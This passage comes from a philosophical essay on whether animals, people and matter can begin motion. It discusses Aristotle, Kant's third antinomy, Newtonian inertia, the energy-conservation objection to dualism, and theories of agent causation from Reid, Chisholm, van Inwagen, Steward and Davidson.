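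Coren thinks the argument rules out only *unqualified* self-motion, because the "something else" can be a part of the animal. He also defends the last premise, which commentators have attacked since antiquity. The premise does look doubtful, because a thing might need all of its parts to move itself. If it stopped when one part stopped, that would show that the part was necessary, but not that the part had been moving the whole.

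Ferro (2022), in *Aristotle on Self-Motion*, argues that Aristotle rejects Plato's self-moving soul but keeps the self-moving animal. Morel (2024), reviewing the book in *Aristotle on Plato*, agrees with this conclusion but doubts that it is new. David Furley had already argued in 1978 that Aristotle's animals are autonomous agents but also depend on the world around them, including the things they perceive and want. Morel still values Ferro's emphasis on how Aristotle's animals alternate between motion and rest, whereas Plato's soul never stops moving.

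The text supports those who say that Aristotle limits self-motion but does not abandon it. He says that animals evidently move themselves in the same chapter in which he traces their movements to food and air. He also needs some notion of self-motion to distinguish a duck that swims against the current from a rag that drifts with it, to use Coren's example. Much of the disagreement, though, comes from different definitions of a self-mover. If a self-mover must start moving with no contribution from outside, Aristotle's animals do not qualify. Sylvia Berryman, whose work Coren discusses, denies that Aristotle required this kind of causal "fresh start". If a self-mover needs only an internal source of movement and some ability to stop, an animal can be one and still depend on food and air.

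### Kant's third antinomy

Kant thought that reason requires both a first source and an earlier cause of everything. *Philosophy and Rhetoric in Kant's Third Antinomy* explains that an antinomy is a conflict between two laws that reason itself has established. Kant warns in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that such conflicts tempt us either to despair of knowing anything or to cling stubbornly to one side. He sets out four antinomies in the chapter *The antinomy of pure reason*, and the third is about freedom.

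The thesis is that some cause must begin a series of events of its own accord, without an earlier cause determining it. Kant argues for it by assuming the opposite, that everything happens by laws of nature alone. Each event then follows from an earlier state. That state must itself have come about at some time, because if it had always existed, its effect would always have existed too. So it needs a still earlier state, and the series of causes is never complete. But the law of nature requires a *sufficient* cause for everything that happens, and Kant thinks an incomplete series cannot provide one.

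The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens by laws of nature. Suppose a cause did begin a series of its own accord. It would go from not acting to acting, and nothing in its earlier state would lead to the later one, so no law would connect the two. Kant argues that we could not fit such an event into a single, connected experience of the world.

The proof of the thesis has the same weakness as Plato's and Aristotle's arguments. In an endless series, every event has a cause that is sufficient to produce it. Kant needs to explain why an event should also require a *complete* series of causes, and a defender of the antithesis can deny that it does. The proof of the antithesis assumes that every state must follow from an earlier one by law, which a believer in freedom denies. Kant argues separately for this law earlier in the *Critique*, and the proof of the antithesis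 depends on that argument.

Kant says that if he now gets up from his chair quite freely, a new series of events begins absolutely with this act, even though in time it only continues an earlier series. He distinguishes being first in time from being first as a cause. Many events come before a person gets up, but her getting up could still be a beginning in Kant's sense if those events did not determine it.

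Kant tries to keep both sides by distinguishing things as they appear to us from things as they are in themselves. The antithesis holds for appearances, which include everything we experience in space and time. If we knew enough about a person's character and circumstances, we could predict her getting up with certainty. But Kant thinks she also has an "intelligible character", which is outside time and so not subject to natural causes, and that her action may be the free effect of this character. His example is a malicious lie. We may trace it to the liar's upbringing and bad company, yet we still blame him as if he had begun the series of events himself. Kant claims only that the laws of nature do not rule out freedom, not that he has proved anybody is free.

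The main objection is that beginning something seems to require time. A person begins to get up when she was not getting up before and now is. An intelligible character outside time does not change, so it is hard to see how it could begin this action at a particular moment. Also, if natural laws connect her getting up with events before her birth, she could have stayed in her chair only if the laws or those events had been different. Her timeless choice would then seem to have to affect what happened before she was born.

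Some defenders of Kant reply that the intelligible character is the same woman, considered apart from the conditions under which we experience her, rather than a second, hidden agent. This makes the theory less strange, but it does not explain how she could have stayed in her chair when considered apart from those conditions if she could not have done so when considered under them.

### From a first mover to human minds

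If the regress argument works, every chain of motion goes back to something that nothing else moved, and this first mover has an internal source of activity. If there was also a first motion in time, no earlier motion determined that it would occur, so its origin was undetermined in at least that respect. But the first mover need not have started from rest. Aristotle's first mover never moves, and the motion it causes has always existed. The first mover also does not need a two-way power to act or refrain, because one that could not help moving things would end the regress just as well.

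These arguments don't settle how many first movers there are, though one would be enough to stop the regress. Plato's Athenian proposes at least two souls, one that does good and one that can do the opposite. He gives no argument for this number, and he goes on to suppose that souls drive the sun and the stars as well. Aristotle prefers a single eternal first mover because he thinks we should not assume more than we need. He also thinks that an animal's soul cannot be that mover. The body carries the soul with it when it moves, so the soul lacks the complete stillness that he requires of the source of an unending motion.

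Kant explicitly acknowledges the same gap. His argument for the thesis concerns the origin of the world. He says that once we have accepted a power to begin a series there, we are permitted to attribute it to things within the world, such as a man getting up from his chair, but this does not prove that they have it. In his remarks on the antithesis, its defender replies that even if such a power exists, it must lie outside the world, and that we may not attribute it to anything inside.

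There could be a world in which a first mover started everything and natural laws fixed all that followed, including every human decision. Some people in that world might reason correctly that motion must have had a first source, but wrongly conclude that they were such sources themselves.

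## What physics says about matter's power to begin motion

Locke's comparison of the billiard ball with the arm distinguishes minds from bodies only if bodies cannot begin motion. That is a claim about physics, and many people in the eighteenth century thought Isaac Newton's work supported it. According to *Kant on the metaphysical foundation of inertia*, writers of the time often cited inertia against materialism because it seemed to show that matter is passive.

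### Inertia and Newton's active principles

Newton, in *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, defines inertia as a power of resisting, by which every body stays at rest or in steady motion in a straight line. Only an impressed force changes this state, and the force does not remain in the body afterwards. A ball rolling across a cloth-covered table needs no force to keep it rolling. It stops because the cloth and the air slow it down.

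Under Newton's laws, only a change of motion needs a cause, which weakens the old regress arguments a little. Aristotle's stick needs a hand behind it for as long as it pushes the stone, but a stone sliding on perfectly smooth ice would keep moving with nothing behind it.

Inertia also makes starting from rest look less important. Newton remarks that rest and motion, as people ordinarily think of them, "are only relatively distinguished". Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres per second brakes, and a cup slides forward along a very slippery table. The passengers see the cup start from rest, but someone beside the track sees it carry on at 30 metres per second. Newton believed in absolute rest, but he admitted that we cannot detect it from the positions of the bodies around us.

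Newton thought that if bodies had only inertia, nothing would ever have moved. In *Opticks*, he calls inertia a "passive Principle" and says that there must also be "active Principles", such as the causes of gravity, fermentation and the cohesion of bodies. *Conservation of Energy* (Pitts 2020) quotes a draft in which Newton gave another example, "the power of life and Will" by which animals move their bodies, and then cancelled it. In that draft, both the will and the cause of gravity are active principles, so active principles are not limited to minds.

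Newton hesitated over whether matter itself has active principles. In *Newton's Quandary about Action at a Distance*, Kochiras notes that particles in *Opticks* "have" inertia but "are moved by" active principles, and she quotes a draft in which Newton says that matter "cannot move itself". His editor Roger Cotes went further and counted gravity among the primary qualities of all bodies, alongside extension and impenetrability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy*.

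Kochiras argues that by "passive" Newton meant unable to add to the total amount of motion in the world, counted without regard to direction. Newton concluded that this total could change, that "motion may be got or lost", from the example of two globes joined by a rod, spinning around their common centre while the centre travels in a straight line. If each globe has a mass of 1 kg and circles the centre at 3 m/s while the centre travels at 4 m/s, the total depends on the position of the rod. When the rod lies along the line of travel, each globe moves at 5 m/s, and their motions add up to 10 kg m/s. When the rod lies across the line, one globe moves at 7 m/s and the other at 1 m/s, and the total is 8 kg m/s.

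Physicists now use two other quantities. Momentum is mass times velocity, so it has a direction. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. In both positions the globes have a total momentum of 8 kg m/s along the line of travel and a total kinetic energy of 25 joules, so neither quantity changes.

When two soft bodies collide and stop, their motion continues as heat, the jostling of particles too small to see. Newton thought this motion disappeared. In the 1840s, James Joule measured the conversion of motion into heat by stirring water with a paddle wheel. The world therefore does not need active principles to replenish its motion, although it does need forces.

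### Kant on lifeless matter

Kant, in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), tries to prove that matter is passive without appealing to experiments. His second law of mechanics is that every change in matter has an external cause, and he argues for it roughly like this:

1. Every change has a cause.
2. We know matter only through the outer senses, so everything true of it concerns the spatial relations between its parts.
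3. So matter can change only by changing its motion.
4. Matter has no inner states that could cause such a change.
5. So every change in matter has an external cause.

Kant then equates inertia with lifelessness. A living substance, he says, can change its own state from inner resources. The only such resource we know of is desire, together with the feelings and the will that depend on it, and the only inner activity we know of is thought. Neither belongs to matter as such, so he concludes that all matter as such is lifeless. To explain a movement by life, we must look for its cause in a different substance bound up with matter. In Jonathan Bennett's free translation, Kant calls the theory that matter itself is alive "the death of all natural philosophy".

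The phrase "as matter" weakens this argument. Making music is not part of what makes something wood, yet a violin is wooden and can make music. Similarly, even if desire is no part of what makes something matter, a suitably arranged piece of matter might still have desires. Kant would need a further argument to show that a brain cannot have them.

Kant's law requires the cause of motion to be external to the part it moves, but that cause can still be inside the same body. In a clock, for example, the spring moves a wheel and the wheel moves a hand. The law therefore allows a body made of several parts to have an internal source of motion.

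For Kant, matter is less passive than "lifeless" suggests. He thinks it fills space by a repulsive force and attracts other matter, and that it has these forces even at rest. He also rejects the idea that a moving body transfers its motion to another when they collide. When an elastic ball hits a stationary one, he says, the stationary ball exerts a force against the first. Locke's description of colliding balls gets the total amount of motion right but leaves out the forces the balls exert on each other.

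### Matter with powers of its own

Other philosophers thought that matter was active from the start. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in his *Specimen Dynamicum* of 1695, held that a body changes in a collision through its own internal force, and that the other body only provides the occasion. On this view, Locke's second ball moves by its own force when the first ball hits it.

John Toland, an Irish freethinker, argued in his *Letters to Serena* (1704) that activity is as essential to matter as extension is, and that bodies that seem to be at rest are holding one another in balance. If he was right, matter never needed anything to set it going. Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and clergyman, argued in 1777 that attraction and repulsion are all we find in matter. Without attraction a body's parts would not hold together, so it would have no shape, and the solidity we feel when we press on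 it is only repulsion. Priestley concluded that matter is not the inert stuff people had imagined, and that they had lost their main reason for denying that it could think.

Later physics is closer to Priestley's view than to the view that matter is inert, since charged particles attract and repel one another and physicists do not expect to find a passive substance beneath them. But this activity has little of what people hoped to find in the will, because a magnet that pulls a nail cannot refrain from pulling it. Priestley held that matter is active, but he also believed that human choices have necessary causes, so his view did not give anyone's actions an undetermined origin.

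### A ball, a jump and a toy

A billiard ball with a mass of 0.17 kg, rolling at 2 m/s, has a momentum of 0.34 kg m/s and a kinetic energy of 0.34 joules. If it hits an equal, stationary ball head-on and no kinetic energy is lost, the first ball stops and the second rolls away at 2 m/s with all of the momentum and energy.

Suppose a 60 kg person jumps, and her centre of gravity rises 0.3 m after her feet leave the floor. This takes about 176 joules of energy, which is her mass times the strength of gravity times the height (60 × 9.8 × 0.3). The energy comes from fuel that her muscles burn. The floor supplies none of it, because the floor does not move while she pushes on it.

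Her momentum comes instead from the floor, which pushes up on her harder than gravity pulls her down. She leaves the floor at about 2.4 m/s, with an upward momentum of about 145 kg m/s. The Earth gets an equal momentum in the opposite direction, but it is so heavy that its motion is too small to notice.

An astronaut floating in empty space, with no floor or other object to push against and nothing to throw, cannot shift her centre of mass, however hard she tries. If she raises her arm, the rest of her body moves slightly the other way. Locke was right that a person can raise an arm without first being pushed, but something else must lose whatever momentum the arm gains.

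A spring-loaded toy can do what the jumper does. A child presses it down until a rubber sucker grips the table. A few seconds later the sucker loses its grip, and the toy jumps 0.3 m into the air with nobody touching it. If the toy weighs 20 grams, the jump takes about 0.06 joules.

| What moves | Where its energy comes from | Where its momentum comes from | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second billiard ball | The first ball | The first ball | The collision |
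| The jumper | Fuel in her muscles | The floor's push | Her decision, and whatever prompted it |
| The toy | Its compressed spring | The table's push | The sucker losing its grip |

A spring-loaded toy starts from rest and uses energy stored inside it, so neither of these is unique to minds. A child put that energy into the spring, but a jumper's muscles also get their energy from outside the body, through food.

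In the field of active matter, physicists study things that keep themselves moving by using up energy. In 2007 Jonathan Howse and his colleagues made plastic spheres less than two thousandths of a millimetre across, coated half of each with platinum, and put them in water containing hydrogen peroxide. The platinum breaks down the peroxide, and the resulting uneven concentration of chemicals around the sphere drives it through the liquid. The sphere moves roughly straight for a few seconds, until random collisions with water molecules turn it in another direction.

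Such particles can also move in groups. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and his colleagues simulated points that all moved at the same speed. Each point repeatedly turned to match the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. When the points were crowded enough and the errors small enough, they began to travel together like a flock, with no leader.

A coated sphere takes its fuel from the liquid, but its own structure turns that fuel into motion in a particular direction. The source of its motion is therefore at least partly internal. Some living cells also propel themselves through liquids. But the sphere has no way to keep itself from moving while there is peroxide around it.

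### Would a non-physical mind break conservation laws?

Nothing in the jump so far needs more than muscles and a floor. But some philosophers think that a decision is an event in a non-physical mind, which then acts on the brain. This view is called interactionist dualism. Leibniz objected in the 1690s that it conflicts with the conservation of momentum and of living force, an ancestor of energy. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, put the modern objection like this:

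1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

"Conserved" does not mean "constant" here, since a brain takes in sugar and gives off heat all day. It means that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across the region's boundary. Physicists write this as

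∂ρ/∂t + ∇·J = 0,

where ρ is the energy per unit of volume at a point, J is the flow of energy there, and ∇·J measures how much more flows out than in. If the energy at a point rises, energy must be flowing in from next door. Pitts gives the example that energy cannot disappear in Cambridge and turn up in Lincoln without crossing the space between.

Many philosophers have found the objection convincing. Daniel Dennett reported that people widely regard the conflict with physics as dualism's "inescapable and fatal flaw". Mario Bunge thought that if minds could create energy, then physics, chemistry, biology and economics would all collapse. This worry is exaggerated because, as Pitts points out, energy could fail to be conserved in a few places inside brains and still be conserved elsewhere.

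Some dualists attack the first premise. In the nineteenth century James Clerk Maxwell and others compared the mind to someone firing a gun, whose finger supplies almost none of the bullet's energy. On this comparison the mind would need to contribute very little energy, but it would still have to contribute some. Others proposed that the mind only moves energy around inside the brain. But if energy vanishes from one spot and appears at another without flowing between them, the mind violates conservation of energy at both spots. W. D. Hart suggested that physical energy turns into psychic energy and back. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram weight moving at 2 metres per second, and it is hard to imagine an answer.

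Cucu and Pitts accept the first premise and reject the second, because conservation depends on a condition. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem that connects conservation laws with symmetries, which are ways in which the laws of a system stay the same. In the simplest case, the equations of motion come from a function called the Lagrangian, L, and the energy E obeys

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t.

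If L does not itself change with time, the right-hand side is zero and the energy stays constant. The energy can change if something outside the system makes L change with time. A soul that acted on a woman's brain when she decided to stand up, but not a minute earlier, would be such an influence, so the mathematics would lead us to expect that energy is not conserved in her brain. Anyone who insists that energy must be conserved there is assuming that nothing non-physical acts on her brain, which is the point in dispute.

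This reply succeeds against anyone who tries to refute dualism with textbook physics. The jumper's own momentum is not conserved either, and nobody considers that a problem, because the floor acts on her. But the total momentum of the jumper and the Earth is conserved, and Pitts accepts that nothing similar would be true of a brain and a soul. Newton's third law would require the brain to push back on the soul, and he says it is not even clear what that would mean.

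Robin Collins offers dualists another reply to the energy-conservation objection in *Modern Physics and the Energy-Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism* (2008). He argues that the role of energy conservation in current physics makes the objection fail against both dualism and agent causation. Cucu and Pitts say he bases this partly on the claim that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has no conservation laws for energy and momentum. They reply that the theory does contain such laws, although the laws' physical meaning is disputed. Pitts argues that general relativity makes it harder for a mind to act on a body.

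We could also look for missing energy. In the 1890s the American scientists Wilbur Atwater and Edward Rosa built a chamber that a person could live in while instruments measured the heat he gave off. *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy* describes how they checked it by heating a wire inside with a known electric current. In one test, the heat they measured differed from the heat they put in by about 0.05 per cent. *The science of life* gives Atwater's results for a man who spent nineteen 24-hour periods in a calorimeter. On average he ate food worth 2,688 kilocalories a day and gave out 2,682.

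This is good evidence that minds do not supply much of the energy for our movements. If anything, the man gave out slightly less than he took in. But the gap of 6 kilocalories is about 25,000 joules, enough for more than 140 of the jumps described above. A soul that only set off a few nerve cells would need too little energy for any measurement of a whole body's heat to detect, since by rough estimates a cell uses less than a billionth of a joule for a single nerve impulse.

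The conservation laws therefore allow interactionist dualism but give no reason to believe it. Energy is conserved wherever physicists have checked carefully, and we normally expect such a pattern to continue. Cucu and Pitts admit that making an exception for brains would be unreasonable without independent arguments for interaction. The experience of acting cannot be such an argument, because raising an arm would feel the same whether or not a soul was involved. Cucu and Pitts think a decent objection to dualism has to come from studying the brain.

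None of this is a problem for a mind that is itself physical. If deciding is something a brain does, a decision can release the energy in a person's muscles without breaking any physical law, just as the sucker releases the spring.

### Atoms that decay without a trigger

A sceptic may say that the toy's jump was already determined when the child pressed it down, and that a real beginning needs an undetermined origin. Physics seems to include undetermined events too. A polonium-210 nucleus may remain unchanged for months and then emit an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, at about 16,000 kilometres per second. The remaining lead nucleus recoils the other way at about 300 kilometres per second. The two momenta cancel, and the energy comes from inside the original nucleus.

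Nothing outside a polonium-210 nucleus has to trigger its decay. Half of any large sample decays within 138 days, half of the remainder within the next 138 days, and so on, so the fraction left after t days is 2^(−t/138). Each nucleus has about a 0.5 per cent chance of decaying on any given day. This chance does not grow as the nucleus gets older, whereas a spring usually becomes more likely to snap as it wears out.

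On standard readings of quantum theory, no hidden difference between two nuclei of the same radioactive isotope explains why one decays today and the other next year. The theory gives the probability that a nucleus will decay in a given period, but nothing earlier determines when it does. In Bohmian mechanics, by contrast, the exact positions of the particles determine when the decay will happen. In the many-worlds interpretation, the decay happens at every possible time, each in a different branch of the universe. We cannot yet tell from experiments which reading is right, so we cannot be certain that decay is undetermined, but it is probably the best candidate we have for an undetermined event.

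Some dualists hope that quantum indeterminacy gives the mind room to act. Friedrich Beck and John Eccles proposed in 1992 that the mind might influence quantum events in the brain without using energy. But if the mind changed the odds of those events, their frequencies would differ from what quantum theory predicts, and experimenters could in principle detect the difference. If it left the odds unchanged, it is hard to see how it could reliably raise a person's arm whenever they wanted.

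On the standard readings, the nucleus can start from rest, its energy and its trigger are internal, and nothing earlier settles when it will decay. It even satisfies the literal wording of the strongest two-way power, since in exactly the same circumstances it might or might not decay. Yet nobody calls it an agent. It has no power to *refrain* from decaying, because no desire or perception affects whether it decays. If a woman's legs straightened at random moments in the way that polonium decays, she would take it for a neurological symptom rather than a series of decisions to get up.

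## Theories of what begins an action

If the decay of a nucleus is not an action, something must distinguish it from a thirsty person getting up from her chair, and philosophers disagree about what. Some think the person herself causes her movement, and that this is different from an event inside her causing it. Others think her thirst and beliefs cause it, and that she needs no special power to begin an action.

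### Reid and the need for a will

Reid agreed with Locke that we learn about active power from our own willing, but he went on to draw a conclusion about which things have it. His argument in *Active Power in General* (Jonathan Bennett's edition of 2004) runs roughly like this:

1. The only active power we can distinctly conceive of is the kind we exercise by willing.
2. Only a being with a will can exercise that kind of power, and a will requires some understanding, because anyone who wills something must have some conception of it.
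3. A power that its owner could never exercise is not a power.
4. So active power probably belongs only to beings with will and understanding, and inanimate things are merely passive.

The weak point is the move from what we can conceive of to what exists. Reid himself remarks that if everyone had been blind, nobody would have had any conception of seeing. Hawks could still have seen in that case, so a power can exist even if we can't conceive of it.

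Reid has a better argument, which relies on power being two-way. Alvarez quotes his claim that "power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it". Without the power not to produce the effect, he thinks, there is only necessity, and he cannot see what, other than a will, could determine how a two-way power is used. This argument excludes fire, which cannot refrain from melting gold, but only by reserving the word "power" for two-way powers. Someone who thinks that fire has a one-way power can agree with Reid about everything fire does.

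Reid has to explain why scientists talk about the powers of magnets. He imagines three people watching a compass needle swing towards a magnet. A sailor says the magnet moves it. A follower of Descartes says a stream of fine matter flows out of the magnet and pushes it. A Newtonian finds no evidence of a stream and admits he does not know the cause. All three still speak of the magnet's power to attract, so Reid concludes that they are using the phrase loosely. Physicists discover the laws by which needles move, but he thinks a law is not an agent. He holds that some real agent, under God's control, produces these changes, but that we don't know what it is.

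In his view, our heartbeat and digestion are not our doing either, because they do not depend on our will. He denies that other animals have the power that makes people accountable, since they seem to follow whichever impulse is strongest at the moment.

Locke had said that uneasiness moves the will, but Reid thinks people need not act on their strongest motive. Alvarez reports that Reid compares motives to advocates arguing before a judge, who can decide for either side. Reid answers the claim that the strongest motive always wins by saying that we need some way to measure a motive's strength other than seeing which one won. He suggests two measures: how much effort it takes to resist the motive, and how far it agrees with our duty and real happiness. Locke's drunkard acts on the weaker motive by the first measure when he stays away from the tavern, and by the second when he goes.

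Reid does not think that people cause all their volitions. An appetite or passion can determine the will, and the action is then voluntary but not free.

### Chisholm's prime movers

Roderick Chisholm, in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964), revived Reid's theory with an argument by elimination. Suppose one man shoots another and is responsible for it. Then at some moment he could have either fired or refrained. If his beliefs and desires caused the shot, Chisholm argues, he could not have refrained, any more than a weak dam could have held back the flood that broke it. But if nothing caused the shot, nobody was responsible for it. He concludes that something other than an event caused the shot, and that this can only be the man.

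Many philosophers reject an early step of this argument by taking "he could have refrained" to mean that he would have refrained if he had chosen to, which can be true even if his desires caused him to fire. This is close to Locke's definition of liberty. Chisholm replies that the man might have been unable to choose differently. He then could not have refrained, even though he would have refrained if he had chosen to. This seems right about the strict sense of "could", in which everything before the choice is the same. Whether responsibility requires that sense is a further question, and someone who thinks it doesn't has no need of Chisholm's conclusion.

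Chisholm borrows two medieval terms, calling event causation "transeunt" and agent causation "immanent". When Aristotle's man moves a stone with a stick, most of the causation is transeunt, and we can trace it back past the hand to muscles and nerves. But somewhere in this series, presumably in the brain, the man causes an event that no other event causes. Chisholm concludes that "each of us, when we act, is a prime mover unmoved".

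Chisholm argues that a person can cause events in his brain without even knowing that he has one, since people make many things happen without knowing it. For example, a man who picks up a staff also moves air particles and takes the weight off some blades of grass. He may cause the brain event unknowingly too, but it helps to cause the staff's motion, whereas the air moves because the staff does.

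Timothy O'Connor defends a more modest version in *Agent causation*. He thinks people are "not wholly moved movers", and that causation by agents and causation by events are two kinds of one more basic idea, that of producing something. He also argues that the theory is compatible with ordinary explanations of actions in terms of reasons. The thirsty person's thirst can then have some influence on her getting up while still leaving her something to contribute.

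### Does the agent cause its own causing?

Agent causation raises a worry similar to the one Locke faced, that a free volition would need an earlier volition behind it. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, put it as a dilemma for anyone who says that actions are events that agents cause. If causing such an event is itself an action, the agent must cause that action too, and also the causing of it, so she performs infinitely many actions whenever she raises an arm. If it is not an action, anyone who holds this view must explain why some causings are actions and others are not.

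Alvarez finds a version of this regress in Reid. Reid holds that agents cause their volitions by exerting active power, and that every exertion of active power requires a volition. Each volition would then need another before it. William Rowe and O'Connor defend Reid by pointing out that he rejected the idea that a person needs one volition to cause another. Alvarez replies that this only replaces one problem with another, because it doesn't explain why a person who can cause a volition directly can't also cause her arm to rise directly.

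Chisholm stops the regress by saying that the agent caused the brain event but "there was nothing that he did to cause it". He then has to explain how this differs from the brain event just happening, since the agent and the event could look the same in both cases. He answers only that in one case the agent caused it. He adds that event causation has the same difficulty, because it is just as hard to say how one event causing another differs from one merely coming before the other.

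This comparison is fair up to a point. We can test whether the stick's motion causes the ball's by holding back the stick and leaving the rest of the table as it was. But we cannot remove the agent from a decision and leave all the events as they were, so we could not discover by experiment that an agent caused a brain event.

Alvarez and Hyman keep agent causation but deny that agents cause their actions. They point out that "a movement of her arm" can mean either her moving the arm or the arm's motion. She causes the motion, and her action is her causing it, which they argue is not a further event for her to cause. Alvarez thinks Reid could have avoided his trouble in the same way, by giving up volitions as links between an agent and her arm. He needed them partly because he thought that matter was inert and a mind had to push it, but people need no such push if they are living bodies that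 can move at will.

This reply stops the regress, but it gives up the idea that an action has a hidden beginning in the brain. Suppose a woman in an experiment wants the brain events that make arms rise to occur, so she raises her arm. Alvarez and Hyman say she makes sure that these events *have* occurred but does not cause them. They suspect that parts of her body cause them. If so, something was already happening in her body before she caused anything.

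### Why at that moment?

The English philosopher C. D. Broad raised a different difficulty in *Determinism, Indeterminism, and Libertarianism* (1934). If an event such as a pang of thirst causes a person to get up, the time of that event helps to explain when she gets up. But if the cause is the person herself, and not anything that happened in her, nothing in the cause seems to explain why she got up at four minutes past three and not at noon, since she existed at both times.

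Defenders of agent causation can reply that a person changes. A woman who gets up for a drink at 3:04 p.m. had the power to get up at noon, but no reason to, because she was not thirsty then. This change explains why she got up in the afternoon, but not why she did so at 3:04 rather than 3:05.

Defenders of agent causation can also deny that a cause must explain the exact moment of its effect. Polonium's instability explains why a nucleus decays, but on the usual readings of quantum theory nothing explains why it decays at one moment rather than another. This seems a good answer to Broad if he is asking how agent causation is possible at all. But it is awkward for a theory of agency, because it makes the timing of an agent's action look like the timing of the decay.

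### If the past left it open, was it luck?

Peter van Inwagen, an American philosopher who believes in free will, developed this worry in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). In his example, Alice must decide whether to lie, and nothing before her decision settles which she will do. Suppose she lies, and God then returns the universe to exactly its state a minute earlier and lets it run again, thousands of times. Alice will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others.

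Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, illustrates the argument with some figures. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, so the share of lies seems to be settling near 30 per cent. The argument then goes:

1. If Alice's decision is undetermined, the share of lies would almost certainly settle at some definite number as the replays went on.
2. If it would, then her lying had that definite probability beforehand.
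3. An act with a definite probability beforehand is a matter of chance, like the toss of a weighted coin, and is not free.
4. So an undetermined act is not free.

Van Inwagen thinks that agent causation does not help, because this argument applies equally whether Alice or an event in her brain caused the lie.

Buchak disputes the first step. A coin's share of heads settles because of the law of large numbers, which applies to repeated trials that all have the same probability of success. To apply it to Alice, we must already assume that her lie has a fixed probability, which is what the argument is meant to show. Without that assumption, Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. Her share of lies would be 10 per cent after 10 replays, 91 per cent after 100 and about 9 per cent after 1,000, and it would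 never settle.

She is right about the theorem. She also argues that physics may not assign a probability to every human act, because quantum theory gives the chances of various results if somebody makes a measurement, but not the chance that anyone will make one. She concedes that this reply is harder to defend if decisions are ordinary events among particles. An act with no probability is also not obviously more under Alice's control than one with a probability of 30 per cent.

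Most critics have attacked the third step. A man who has a 30 per cent chance of lying may still lie deliberately and for a reason, unlike a coin, which does not choose how it lands. In *On Freedom's Mystery*, van Woudenberg (2020) considers four possible meanings of "chance": that an act is unpredictable, has no determining cause, is outside the agent's control, or is unintended. He concludes that the argument fails on each. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Seth Shabo restates the challenge without words like "chance" or "luck", asking how an exercise of free will differs in any relevant way from an outcome that somebody has openly randomised.

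Alice's lie differs from the decay of a nucleus because she means to tell it and understands what she is doing. It is harder to explain why she lied rather than told the truth. Her reasons for lying explain the lie, and her reasons for honesty would have explained her telling the truth, but she had both sets of reasons in every replay. Adding that Alice herself is the cause does not help, because she was there in every replay too. A defender of agent causation has to say that nothing further explains why she did one rather than the other, and that she controls what she does anyway. That may be true, but it is hard to see what would persuade someone who doubts it.

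### Steward's idea of settling

Reid and Chisholm connected the power to begin with moral responsibility. Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), separates the two. She thinks agency is a power that many animals share, and that it would conflict with determinism even if no creature were responsible for anything. In her view, to act is to settle something that was not settled until the time of acting. For example, a dog that turns left on a path settles which way it goes, and until then it could have gone either way.

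Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, describes what she takes to be the ordinary concept of an agent. An agent can move at least parts of its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has at least simple states such as wanting, perceiving and trying. It also settles some of its own movements, so that they are not the inevitable result of what came before. This last feature is the one that conflicts with determinism.

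Randolph Clarke objects that "settle" also has a weaker meaning, in which a court can settle a dispute today even if the laws of nature had fixed its verdict long ago. He asks why agents must settle things in the stronger sense. Steward concedes that she cannot separate the two meanings just by referring to when something is settled, because the same ambiguity recurs. She also admits that she focused too much on one of the theories that reconcile agency with determinism. But she thinks that which concept people have is an empirical question, and that common intuitions and studies of how children come to understand animals support the stronger one. She does not claim that this evidence is conclusive.

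Even if she is right about the concept, it may not fit any real animal. People could believe deeply, and from an early age, that dogs settle things, and still be wrong. Locke's argument had a similar gap between the idea of a beginning and the power to make one.

John Bishop doubts that an animal can control its own neurons. Steward agrees with him that an animal's doings consist entirely in the activity of its parts, with no input from outside the physical world, but she thinks that a whole can influence its parts. A driver who presses the clutch pedal moves the clutch plates, even if she has never heard of them, and an animal can similarly cause changes in neurons it knows nothing about. Steward admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the clutch plates are not part of the driver as neurons are part of the animal.

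Steward also argues from coincidence. When an animal dances, huge numbers of neurons fire in just the right combinations at each stage. Earlier firings and physical laws might account for each firing, but Steward thinks they do not explain why all the firings fit together so well. Her explanation is that the animal was trying to dance. In her view, the animal coordinates its parts *as* it tries, and this coordination is part of the trying rather than the effect of an earlier trying that set off the neurons.

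Practice and evolution can also explain the coordination, which makes this argument less persuasive. The right neurons may fire together because earlier attempts strengthened the connections between them, and those attempts are ordinary past causes.

Helen Beebee suggests that an animal can play a real part in what it does even if earlier small-scale events were sufficient for its movement. It might still be true, for instance, that a woman would not have gone to the shops if she had not wanted bread. Steward answers that this makes the woman's desire relevant but does not make her an agent, just as a stone's mass is relevant to whether it breaks a window but does not make the stone an agent. Steward allows that wholes such as whirlpools may influence their parts in a deterministic world, but she thinks agency also requires that it remain open to the agent whether to act. She grants Beebee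 that her own deepest commitment is to the claim that the world is not deterministic, which she finds plausible for independent reasons.

Steward's theory covers more creatures than Reid's, but van Inwagen's replay argument applies to it too. If God replays the dog's walk and the dog turns right in only some of the replays, we can ask what made the difference. "The dog settled it" is true in every replay, so it doesn't explain the difference.

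### Beliefs and desires as causes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that actions do not need a special kind of cause. The thirsty person wants a drink and believes she can get one in the kitchen. This desire and belief are together her reason for getting up, and they also cause her to do it. Suppose the doorbell also rang, giving her two good reasons to get up, but she got up only because she was thirsty. Davidson's theory has a simple explanation of this "only because", which is that her thirst caused the movement and the bell did not. Philosophers call his theory the event-causal theory, or the standard story.

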